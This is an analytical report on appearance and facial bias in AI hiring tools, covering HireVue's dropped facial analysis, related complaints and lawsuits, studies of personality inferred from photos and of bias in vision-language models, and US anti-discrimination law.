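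The other results are weaker. In the full model, African-American speakers gained one place from the edit, and older people lost six when they were made to look younger. Mujtaba and Mahapatra's summary of improvements covers only the face-only model, where every group gained under this selection rule. The age ratios are also based on very few clips. The choice of 200 places favours large disparities, because the researchers tried several cut-offs and kept those that showed the most bias. With more places, the ratios in the original ratings move closer to 1.

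Mujtaba and Mahapatra describe the changes as substantial improvements in fairness, but for men, the face-only model merely reversed the imbalance. Men's selection rate was originally 0.29 times women's, and after the edit women's was 0.30 times men's. They reply that a ratio above 1, as men then had, is no problem in an audit, which only needs to show that the model is sensitive to the attribute. That is reasonable if the edit changed only the attribute.

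The reversal gives some reason to doubt that it did. If looking male were the only cause of the original gap, men edited to look like typical women should have been selected about as often as women. The edit may have exaggerated feminine features. It may also have added a smile, smoothed the skin or made the men look younger, if those features were associated with "female" in the images the network learned from. Or the men may have had other qualities that the model scored highly, but that their male appearance had outweighed.

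After changing each attribute, the researchers also moved the face in a direction that the network had learned from celebrity images and that was meant to remove visible flaws. They describe this step only for the edited faces, so some of the rise could come from a more polished picture. They could have measured this effect by applying the same step to otherwise unedited pictures of the men.

To check the edits, Mujtaba and Mahapatra trained another model to recognise sex, ethnicity and age. It correctly labelled 85% of the men before editing and 23% afterwards. For people aged 40 or over, the share fell from 85% to 17%. But for African-American speakers, it fell only from 92% to 68%, so the small effect on their selection in the full model may simply mean that many of the edits failed. The check also can't detect unwanted changes in expression, attractiveness or lighting.

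The edits also did not change the sound or words, so the full model received men's voices with women's faces. Its training data probably contained few such combinations, so its response to them may not indicate how it treats real women. Mujtaba and Mahapatra suggest editing voices and words in future work.

Newer editing methods are designed for tighter control. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) turns a single real photograph into ten versions covering five racial groups and two genders. The background, clothing, pose and expression are meant to stay the same. Asking people to rate each version's smile and attractiveness would be a useful check, since an edit can preserve an expression and still make a face better-looking.

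### Can software strip out race and gender?

In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) raise a more basic objection to companies that sell hiring software as a cure for discrimination. They argue that race and gender aren't separate attributes that an engineer can remove from a person. They searched the websites and white papers of Retorio, myInterview and HireVue (which had by then dropped facial analysis) for marketing claims about bias, diversity, race and gender.

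Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". It said it compared the average personality scores of groups, such as men and women, and would adjust its data if it found significant differences. Drage and Mackereth object that race and gender also shape how people speak and present themselves, and how others interpret them. An employer's idea of a good "culture fit" may already favour people who resemble its current staff, and equal average scores would not remove that preference.

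Drage and Mackereth examined what the companies promised, not how their software scored candidates. Their account of BR's results comes from the same press report as the table of trait changes above, so it isn't independent confirmation. They rightly note that the experiment didn't prove bias against racialised candidates. But they go too far in concluding that it showed the scores had at best a tangential connection with the Big Five, because a score can shift with the background and still contain some information about personality. Measuring how much would require comparing many people's scores with their results on an established personality test.

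Their objection also applies to *Behind the Screens*. Editing a man's face doesn't show how the model would have scored him if he had lived as a woman, because his voice, words and experience stay the same. Mujtaba and Mahapatra acknowledge that nobody can meaningfully change a person's ethnicity or gender in this way. Their results are easier to defend as evidence about faces than about gender as a whole. BR's bookshelf test avoids this problem because adding or removing a bookshelf doesn't change the person in front of it.

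Drage and Mackereth also worked with Cambridge computer science undergraduates on a public demonstration, the Personality Machine. Visitors to the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine by Group Lima* page can watch their Big Five scores change as they alter the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter. Euan Ong, one of the students, says in the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* that such models often pick up accidental links between personality ratings and image properties such as brightness. Ong calls the tool "a toy version" of the models the students believe companies use. It shows how the fault can arise, but only tests like BR's can establish whether a particular commercial product has it.

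## HireVue: facial analysis adopted, then dropped

On 12 January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from its new scoring models. By then a privacy group had filed a complaint against the company and a consultancy had audited it. Neither the complaint nor the audit includes a counterfactual test, so they don't show whether HireVue's scores depended on candidates' looks.

### What the software measured

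Harwell (2019), in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, described the earlier system for the Washington Post. HireVue had launched its automated assessments in 2014, and by late 2019 more than 100 employers used them, including Hilton and Unilever. A standard assessment took 30 minutes and yielded up to 500,000 data points. To build a model for a job, HireVue had the employer's current staff take the same assessment, then matched their answers with their past performance, such as whether they had met sales quotas. HireVue therefore trained these models on job performance, whereas it trains its current ones on raters' scores.

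HireVue measured faces using facial action units, which are codes for visible movements of facial muscles. One unit stands for raising the corners of the lips, as in a smile, and another for lowering the brows. Software estimates which units are active in each frame of the video, and a model can then use summaries such as how often a candidate smiled. HireVue used these movements to judge, for instance, how excited a candidate seemed about a task.

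Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who studies emotion, doubted that such judgements were sound. She and four senior scientists had assessed more than 1,000 papers on facial expressions and found that software had become good at detecting facial movements but remained poor at working out what those movements meant. People scowl when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating or confused.

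Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, replied that recruiters already reject people for their looks and clothes, and that algorithms eliminate most of this. Retorio later also compared its software with human interviewers, but did so to defend letting appearance count.

### Where the 29% figure comes from

Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organisational psychologist, told Harwell that facial action units can make up 29% of a person's score, with words and voice making up the rest. His use of "can" suggests that the share may have differed between models. According to *In re HireVue*, a case page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, the company gave a range of 10% to 30%.

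HireVue later gave much lower numbers. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, quotes HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, as saying that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for roles with a lot of customer contact. Neither Harwell nor Kahn explains how HireVue calculated its figures, but the figures needn't contradict each other, because a feature's share of the score is not the same as the accuracy it adds.

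Suppose a measure of the words correlates at 0.40 with job performance, a measure of the face correlates at 0.365, and the two correlate at 0.80 with each other. If all three have a standard deviation of 1, the best linear prediction is

*score* = 0.300 × *words* + 0.125 × *face*

Facial data makes up 29% of the score's total weight. Yet the score correlates with performance at 0.407, compared with 0.400 for the words alone, because most of the information in the face is already in the words. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely.

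A face measure that adds only a little accuracy can still greatly affect individual scores. In the example, if two candidates' words are equally good but one has a face measure one standard deviation lower, that candidate scores 0.31 standard deviations lower, enough to drop from the middle of the field to about the 38th percentile.

### How muscle movements can carry appearance

Smiling is a behaviour, but a person's appearance can affect how well software detects it. A beard can hide the corners of the mouth, and thick-framed glasses can hide the brows. Suppose two men each smile for 40% of an answer. If the software detects 90% of the clean-shaven man's smiling and 60% of the bearded man's, it records 36% for the clean-shaven man and 24% for the bearded man. A model that rewards smiling then gives the bearded man a lower score for the same behaviour. The software could also detect an expression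 that isn't there, for example by classifying naturally low brows as a frown.

Larsen said that HireVue had trained its algorithms on the most diverse set of facial action units available, including data from people in many countries. Diverse training data can reduce such errors but doesn't guarantee that the software works equally well on every face.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), which reports on an audit HireVue commissioned, contains the most direct sign of a problem in HireVue's own product. It records a concern that the system would disproportionately flag candidates with head or face coverings for human review. Nobody knew whether this would help or hurt them, according to the report. ORCAA gives no figures on how often it happened.

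Some candidates also worried that a cluttered background would lower their grade, though Harwell reports no evidence that it did. Online guides advised them to sit in front of a clean white wall.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

EPIC filed its complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, on 6 November 2019. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, and EPIC accused HireVue of both.

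The deception claim depended on the definition of facial recognition. HireVue told candidates that it "does not use facial recognition technology" and doesn't track facial features to identify people. That statement could be true in the everyday sense of facial recognition, which is working out who someone is. But EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) cites a broader FTC definition, which includes technology that analyses the geometry of a face to predict expression or emotion. HireVue's statement was false under that definition.

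A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. EPIC argued that candidates lost privacy and job opportunities to secret algorithms, and that they couldn't see their scores, challenge them meaningfully or opt out. EPIC also objected that HireVue had not established that its assessments were accurate or free of bias. It is reasonable to expect a company that sells hiring tests to establish this, but EPIC's objection isn't evidence that the scores were biased.

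EPIC asked the FTC to investigate and to issue an injunction. Its case page lists no FTC ruling.

### The audit

In 2019 HireVue declined to open its system to an independent audit, though Larsen said the company was exploring the idea. ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue in April and May 2020. O'Neil is a data scientist known for a book on the harms of algorithms.

ORCAA began by asking people affected by the software, including HireVue's own teams, a customer, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, how it could fail. ORCAA then reviewed HireVue's documents on how it builds and tests its models, and the two companies agreed on remedies. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

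The audit covered only pre-built assessments that score general competencies, such as adaptability, in students and others early in their careers. It did not cover custom assessments that predict performance at a particular employer, the kind Larsen had described to Harwell. HireVue called the audited assessment "a representative use case" in its press release, but ORCAA wrote that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, so HireVue doesn't appear to have been looking for an easy one.

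HireVue tested its models for adverse impact by race, ethnicity, gender and age. It dropped input features that both correlated highly with race, gender or age and were not very predictive, so a feature that correlated highly with gender but predicted well could stay. ORCAA describes no test for attractiveness, glasses or lighting, and comparisons between men and women can miss the effects of these factors.

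The audit led to a correction, but it concerned short answers rather than appearance. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little speech to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in human review rates. ORCAA doesn't report how the change affected those candidates' chances.

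ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which remedies were in place. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are "simply good PR". The HireVue audit still revealed useful details, including the limits that the press release made unclear.

### Why HireVue dropped the picture

HireVue stopped building visual features into new models early in 2020, before the audit and the January 2021 announcement. According to ORCAA, it was still removing them from older models in December 2020, as each came up for annual review. Some models therefore probably kept scoring facial movements through much of 2020.

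Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, gives two reasons for dropping facial analysis. For most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did. Software had also become better at analysing language, so visual analysis no longer added much. This fits Booth and colleagues' mock interviews, in which voice and picture added almost nothing to the words.

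Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, told Kahn that facial analysis "wasn't worth the incremental value" given people's concerns about bias. Kahn reports that the company acted partly in response to criticism, and EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to defend an unpopular feature that adds 0.25%. Neither Zuloaga nor Parker said HireVue had found bias in its facial scores.

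HireVue had less reason to drop facial analysis for customer-facing jobs, where its contribution was 4% and, as Zuloaga told SHRM, smiling might matter. Some of the information HireVue gave up may have been relevant to those jobs.

### HireVue's research on attractiveness

HireVue has also studied candidates' looks directly. *Beauty Bias* (Zuloaga, 2020) reports that the company trained a neural network to predict how attractive people would find a candidate. The company says the network was built only for research and "has not been and will not be deployed" for customers. The results below are the company's own.

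For one job, HireVue compared human ratings of recorded interviews with the scores of a model trained to predict objective job performance. The human ratings correlated with attractiveness at 0.32, while the correlation for the model's scores was negligible. If this is right, the raters favoured attractive candidates, although looks had little to do with performance, and training the model on job results kept it from learning that preference.

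The second job was at a clothing and housewares shop that hired 10% of its applicants. An applicant whose looks people rated 7 out of 10 was twice as likely to get the job as one rated 3. HireVue had no performance data, so it trained a model on the hiring decisions. Zuloaga reports that attractiveness correlated at 0.87 with the human decisions and 0.15 with the model's scores, and attributes the difference to leaving out inputs that correlate highly with attractiveness.

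That comparison may be misleading, because 0.87 can't be a correlation across individual applicants. If applicants' attractiveness follows a bell curve and a shop hires only the most attractive 10%, the correlation between attractiveness and being hired is still below 0.6. Zuloaga seems to have grouped applicants of similar attractiveness and correlated the groups' hiring rates with attractiveness, which removes most of the individual variation.

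Suppose the average rating is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.5 points. A doubling of the hiring rate between 3 and 7 then implies a correlation of about 0.08 across individuals. That figure is low partly because hiring is a yes-or-no outcome, while the model gives a graded score. Allowing for this raises the comparable figure to about 0.14. Zuloaga doesn't say whether the model's 0.15 was a correlation across individuals or came from group averages. If it was across individuals, the model followed looks about as closely as the shop did, but if it came from group averages, the model followed them much less closely.

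The article also does not establish how HireVue's face-scoring models treated attractive candidates. It appeared months after HireVue had stopped building such models, and the only nonverbal input it mentions is tone of voice.

### What the removal changed

About 20% of HireVue's customers used its automated scoring in January 2021, according to Kahn. The rest had people review the recordings, so removing facial analysis changed nothing for their candidates.

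After HireVue dropped facial analysis, the video image could no longer directly affect a score given by the software. An undated HireVue help page still lists facial expressions and eye movements among the things that matter, but it probably predates the change, since the company's 2026 guide rules out facial expressions.

The same help page also says that the software may transcribe an answer wrongly if the candidate is hard to understand, for instance because of a speech impediment.

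This problem is central to *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado filed in March with state and federal agencies against HireVue and the software company Intuit. The complaint concerns speech and access rather than appearance. The ACLU filed it on behalf of D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf and speaks with a deaf accent. D.K. had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons and earned a bonus in each. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue video interview.

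D.K. requested live captions written by a person. According to the ACLU, Intuit told her that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option when the interview started. She relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which were less accurate. Intuit rejected her in August, and six weeks later she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

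The ACLU argues that HireVue's software probably mis-transcribed her speech and scored her lower as a result. It cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. The ACLU reports no test of HireVue's own transcription.

Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The ACLU's evidence that software scored the interview is indirect. D.K. inferred it from the feedback email's return address and generic wording. If Friedman is right, the claim about automated scoring fails, but the claim about captions doesn't depend on how the interview was scored.

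In April 2026 the complaint was still with an administrative agency, and HRExaminer's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation* noted that outsiders could see little of its progress. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a case page from the legal advocacy group Public Justice, lists no outcome.

### The Illinois biometric suit

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric identifiers, such as scans of face geometry. In *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), filed in a Cook County court on 27 January, Kristen Deyerler accused HireVue of violating this law. The case moved to federal court, where a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in February 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Stuck With Proposed Illinois Biometric Data Class Action* (2024), the judge rejected the claim that HireVue had profited from selling biometric data,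 because the plaintiffs had alleged only that it profited from selling software.

Two years later, three applicants and HireVue agreed to end a federal biometric suit before the same judge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) reports a settlement for Illinois residents who completed a HireVue video interview between 27 January 2017 and 25 June 2026. The start date is exactly five years before Deyerler sued, which suggests that the settlement covers the same claims.

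Residents had until 13 October 2026 to claim an estimated $150 each. At that rate, $3.75 million would pay at most 25,000 people, before any legal costs. Payment in a class settlement requires a court's final approval.

The settlement covers people who completed a video interview, however the employer assessed it. The settlement period therefore doesn't show that HireVue kept scoring faces, even though it runs more than five years past the company's January 2021 announcement. The suit that ended in January 2026 also concerned voice data, which HireVue still needs to transcribe answers.

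## Personality read from photographs, and general-purpose vision models

HireVue dropped facial analysis because it added little to the prediction of job performance. But in 2025 four finance researchers reported that scores computed from a single photograph could help predict where business school graduates had studied, what they earned and how long they stayed in their first job. If a face carries such information, an employer could argue that appearance is relevant to the job.

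### The faces of 96,909 graduates

For *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) began with the LinkedIn profiles of 235,930 people who earned a full-time MBA at one of 110 leading American schools between 2000 and 2023. About 146,000 had a profile picture. After excluding pictures that the software couldn't process and people whose first job was abroad, the researchers had a sample of 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

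The software came from another team. Kachur and colleagues collected photographs and Big Five questionnaires from volunteers, then trained neural networks to predict the answers from the faces. The predictions correlated with the questionnaires at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait. Even at 0.36, the predictions account for only 13% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Co-workers' judgements of someone's personality do somewhat better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41.

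The photo scores were fairly stable. They varied much less between neutral and smiling pictures of the same person than between people. For 273 graduates, scores from LinkedIn pictures resembled those from school directory photographs taken an average of eight years earlier. Retorio's scores, by contrast, changed when a bookshelf appeared in the background. The stability of the photo scores doesn't show that the software measures personality, because the shape of a face is stable too.

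Guenzel and colleagues then predicted each career outcome from the five photo scores together, and compared the fifth of graduates with the best predicted outcomes to the fifth with the worst. The figures below adjust for race, age, graduation year, attractiveness, and features of the picture such as blur, glasses and smiling, except in the second row. From the third row on, they also compare people from the same school.

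| Outcome | Men: top fifth compared with bottom | Women: top fifth compared with bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of business school | 2.6 places better | 6.6 places better |
| Pay in first job, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Pay in first job | 4.3% higher | 4.7% higher |
| Pay in first job, within the same occupation | 2.8% higher | 4.2% higher |
| Pay growth over five years | 2.2 points more | 2.4 points more |
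| Time at first employer | 20% longer | 37% longer |

The best combination of traits differs from row to row. Extraversion, for example, goes with higher starting pay but a shorter stay.

These averages are a poor guide to any one person's outcome. The middle half of the men earned between about $89,000 and $179,000 in their first job. Because pay varied this much, a man from the top fifth would earn more than a man from the bottom fifth in about 55% of pairings before most of the controls are applied, and 52% after. The photo scores alone explained 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but reply that employers also use school rank, which explains little too.

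They describe the link between photo personality and pay as stronger than the one between attractiveness and pay. That comparison favours personality, because the personality figures (4.3% for men and 4.7% for women) measure the gap between the top and bottom fifths, while the attractiveness figures (1.4% and 0.7%) measure the effect of one standard deviation. On a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the matching effect of attractiveness is about 3.9% for men and 2.0% for women. This is close to the personality figure for men but still well below it for women.

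Some of the personality effect may come from attractiveness, because the researchers controlled for looks with face-rating software, which matches people's ratings only roughly. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested three such programs, including one trained on the same set of rated photographs, and found that they correlated with people's ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61.

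Guenzel and colleagues also checked whether the photo scores were just a proxy for academic ability. They obtained grades and admission test scores for 1,374 students at several top schools, which correlated only weakly with the photo scores. After controlling for grades and test scores, the pay gap between the top and bottom fifths was still 22% for men and close to 16% for women. But the pay analysis included only 217 women, and none of the five traits was statistically significant for them. Sorting people by a fitted prediction always produces some gap, and in a sample this small, chance alone would produce one of roughly 16%. For the 883 men, chance would produce a gap of about 14%, so the evidence for them is somewhat better.

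### Predicting pay by predicting how people are treated

Revelio Labs, which supplied the pay data, doesn't see anyone's contract. It estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The photo scores therefore predict what kind of job a graduate got, and in most cases someone who had met the graduate decided that. The study doesn't measure how well anyone did the work.

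Race also predicts pay in the same data. With all the controls in place, Black men earned 3.5% less than white men, and Black women 7.3% less than white women. A model can predict pay or promotion correctly by learning how employers treat people with certain faces, so predicting pay doesn't make jaw shape a qualification any more than it makes race one.

Suppose a company employs 100 people with narrow faces and 100 with round faces, and promotes 20 of the first group and 10 of the second. Two different situations could lie behind these numbers:

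| Situation | Narrow faces: good performers | Narrow faces: promoted | Round faces: good performers | Round faces: promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers favour narrow faces | 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Narrow faces go with better work | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

A model trained on the promotion records will give narrow-faced people a 20% chance of promotion and round-faced people a 10% chance. These predictions are correct whether managers are biased or narrow-faced people really tend to do better work, and the records can't be used to determine which is true. If the company hires 50 narrow-faced applicants, it can expect 20 good performers in either case. If it hires 25 from each group, it can expect 20 good performers if managers are biased, but only 15 if narrow-faced people tend to do better work. So if managers are biased, screening by face gains the company nothing and shuts out people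 who would have done the job equally well.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to measure work without anyone seeing the worker. A company could randomly assign written customer questions to its support staff and count how many each person resolves. If narrow-faced staff resolve no more questions than their colleagues but get more promotions, the promotions reflect how managers treat them. Random assignment matters because managers might otherwise give their favourites the easier questions.

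Many ordinary performance figures don't meet this standard. Sales, for example, depend partly on how customers react to the seller. Guenzel and colleagues cite research by Peng and colleagues on whether financial analysts' faces are related to the accuracy of their forecasts. Accuracy is a better measure than pay, since anyone can check a forecast against what happened. But an analyst whom company managers like may get better information from them. Even when nobody sees the person doing the work, a difference in performance could come from earlier treatment, for instance if good-looking people had received more training. The face would then predict performance, but not because it revealed an inborn trait.

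HireVue's research on attractiveness comes closer to the right comparison. Attractiveness was almost unrelated to the scores of the model trained on objective performance, which fits the explanation based on treatment. But that result covers only one job and concerns attractiveness rather than personality.

The best argument for the personality explanation is that the photo scores behave somewhat like questionnaire scores. In earlier research based on questionnaires, conscientiousness and extraversion were the traits most strongly linked to job performance. Photo scores for the same two traits were the main positive predictors of men's pay in the LinkedIn data, although conscientiousness was no longer significant when the researchers compared men from the same school. Giving the graduates a personality questionnaire would test the explanation more directly. If the photo scores still predicted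 pay among people with the same answers, they would have to reflect something the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as how others respond to the face.

In the newer version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) add that people tend to enter occupations that value their photo-inferred traits, and earn more when those traits suit the work. This also fits both explanations, because employers may hire people who look right for a role and pay them more for that reason.

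The researchers warn against using their results to screen applicants. They call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form" because it judges people by features they can hardly change. They note that a company could program its software to select equal shares of each ethnic group, but the software would still accept some white men and reject others because of their faces. Such screening also weakens the incentive to improve traits such as conscientiousness, since the improvement may never show in a photograph. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, published by the business school where two of the researchers work, reports their concern that facial features plausibly correlate with how others perceive a person, so using them in hiring could reinforce existing biases.

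### First impressions learned from captions

Unlike the software in the MBA study, which learned from questionnaires, general-purpose vision models learn from pictures and text on the web, so they can learn to associate faces with particular traits even if no one trains them to. CLIP, a kind of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns to match images with their captions. It turns each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the text belongs to the image. Developers have built CLIP into many other systems, including chatbots that accept pictures.

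Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested whether 43 CLIP models reproduce people's first impressions. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces that at least 30 people each had rated on 34 attributes. To find out how outgoing a face seemed to a model, they compared the image with the phrases "a photo of someone who is outgoing" and "a photo of someone who is shy":

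*association* = cos(*image*, *outgoing*) − cos(*image*, *shy*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The team then calculated the rank correlation between these associations and the human ratings across all the faces. The table gives the average for models trained on three amounts of data.

| Impression | 80 million image-text pairs | 400 million | 2.3 billion |
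|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Weight | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Outgoing | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Happiness and weight are at least partly visible in a picture, but intelligence and trustworthiness are not, so a model whose ratings of those invisible traits correlate with people's has learned a stereotype. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that models pick up impressions of invisible traits only from the largest dataset. That holds for trustworthiness, but models trained on 400 million image-text pairs had already learned much of the human impression of who looks smart.

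The more closely people agreed about an attribute, the more closely the models matched them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 across the 34 attributes). A model trained on averaged interview ratings also keeps the preferences that raters share, but nobody rated faces to train CLIP. An employer could therefore avoid biased training ratings and still introduce a shared preference by using a ready-made vision model.

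Wolfe and colleagues found no detectable effect of model size. *Data Matters Most* reports that larger image networks reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP models but increased both gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on public data.

Neither paper tests a hiring decision. *Lookism* (Gulati, Lepri and Oliver, 2024) called on computer vision researchers to systematically study bias based on appearance, or lookism, which had received much less attention in the field than bias based on gender, race or age.

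### Showing candidates to multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text, so a recruiter can give it a photograph and a CV and ask it to rate the candidate. Most tests of such models use still photographs. The test closest to an interview used five-second clips, which are far shorter than a real answer.

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and LLaVA, on photographs of 462 people with and without a beauty filter. Everyone wore the same clothes and had a neutral expression against a plain background. Human raters had found 96% of the faces more attractive after filtering, and none less attractive. The models had to choose between two answers to questions such as "Is the person in the picture (a) confident or (b) insecure". The 91 pairs of answers covered character traits, social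 circumstances and occupations such as doctor or nurse. The team varied the order of the options and repeated every question, for about seven million prompts in all.

On average, the filter had a statistically significant effect on a model's answers for 84% of the trait pairs. For pairs that set a good trait against a bad one, the figure was 93%, and the filtered faces nearly always got more of the good traits. These percentages don't measure how many answers changed. With 462 faces in each group, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations is enough to be significant. The models saw only a face and couldn't decline to answer, so the test shows what they associate with good looks, not how they would weigh looks against a CV.

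The filter may have changed more than attractiveness. Five of the seven models distinguished more strongly between men and women in the filtered pictures, so the filter may have made women look more feminine or men more masculine.

In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) asked eight multimodal models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to judge invented applicants for jobs as a designer, a software developer and a regulatory specialist. Each model answered ten questions about an applicant's competence, first from the CV alone and then with a picture added. The 3,000 generated pictures kept the same face but changed the scene, for example from a professional portrait to a hobby. The experiment therefore tested the effect of clothing and background, like the Bavarian test of Retorio, and not of facial attractiveness.

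The pictures produced stronger halo effects than written descriptions of hobbies did. The short clips, which included simulated interviews, also produced halo effects. The written descriptions had little effect on most models. Adding a paragraph about hiking raised GPT-4o's total over the ten questions by only 0.2 points, but lowered a small Llama model's total by 2.3.

Kim and colleagues counted a halo effect only if the picture changed the ratings and the model's written reasons departed from the CV enough to account for the whole change. This method can miss real effects, because a picture that changed the ratings but not the reasons would not count. It also relies on the written reasons reflecting what determined the rating, which they may not do.

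Another test, from *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), used videos of people who differed in age, gender and skin tone. One question was whether the person shown was qualified for a given profession, which nobody could judge from appearance. The paper reports p-values of 0.87 to 0.99 for closed models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and interprets them as persistent bias. P-values that high ordinarily mean the data contain no evidence of a difference, so they are a poor basis for calling the models biased.

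*PopResume* (2026) compares scores for CVs with and without a synthetic profile photograph. It measures the direct effect of a demographic attribute such as race, meaning the part of a difference in scores that doesn't pass through other things in the CV, such as qualifications. Adding photographs noticeably increased this effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, probably because a photograph makes the attribute easier for a model to detect. There was no such increase in the other 12, so a photograph doesn't always make scoring less fair.

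Generated photographs also make it harder to test whether a model responds to race. Alvero and colleagues examined 51,300 faces that 27 image generators produced from prompts that never mentioned beauty. On the two main automated measures of attractiveness, white faces scored 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations above Black faces, compared with 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs of real people. If a model rates a generated white candidate higher than a generated Black one, it may be responding to race, attractiveness or both. Researchers could reduce this problem by matching the faces on human ratings of attractiveness before the test.

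Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025. Employers can now use far more capable models, which may treat photographs differently.

AI-generated faces can also affect how people judge real candidates. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Participants who had first seen AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs of real people had no such effect. If professional interview raters are affected in the same way, the ratings used to train a scoring model will depend partly on which faces the raters saw beforehand.

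## United States law: when an appearance effect becomes discrimination

In a hypothetical case, an American employer uses an automated scorer to decide which candidates for an office job to meet. The scorer rates recorded interviews out of five and deducts 0.3 points from candidates who wear a headscarf, have darker skin, have a facial difference such as a large scar, weigh more than average or look plain. None of these characteristics is relevant to the job.

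All five deductions are construct contamination, but that alone doesn't make them illegal. American employers may generally reject an applicant for any reason, even a poor one, unless a statute forbids it.

| The scorer marks down | Federal statute | Main difficulty for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Headscarves | Title VII (religion) | Too few wearers for firm statistics |
| Darker skin | Title VII (race and color) | Nobody intended the deduction |
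| Facial difference | Americans with Disabilities Act | Finding out that the face affected the score |
| Higher weight | Usually none | Most courts don't treat weight alone as an impairment |
| Plain looks | None | A claim needs a link to sex, race, age or disability |

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The law covers disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating someone worse for one of these reasons. It also covers disparate impact, which is using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without adequate justification.

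The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

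An employer who chose to deduct points for headscarves would be liable for disparate treatment. In EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch (2015), a clothing shop rejected a Muslim woman because her headscarf broke its dress policy. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not make a religious practice a factor in hiring, even if it only suspects that the practice is religious. In the example, the scorer learned the deduction from its training ratings, so the employer did not choose it.

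Lawyers can argue either way about whether an unintended deduction counts as disparate treatment. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Court said that causation under Title VII is tested by changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. A counterfactual test uses the same method, so if the same answer passes with lighter skin and fails with darker skin, color made the difference. But disparate treatment also requires intent, which software does not have.

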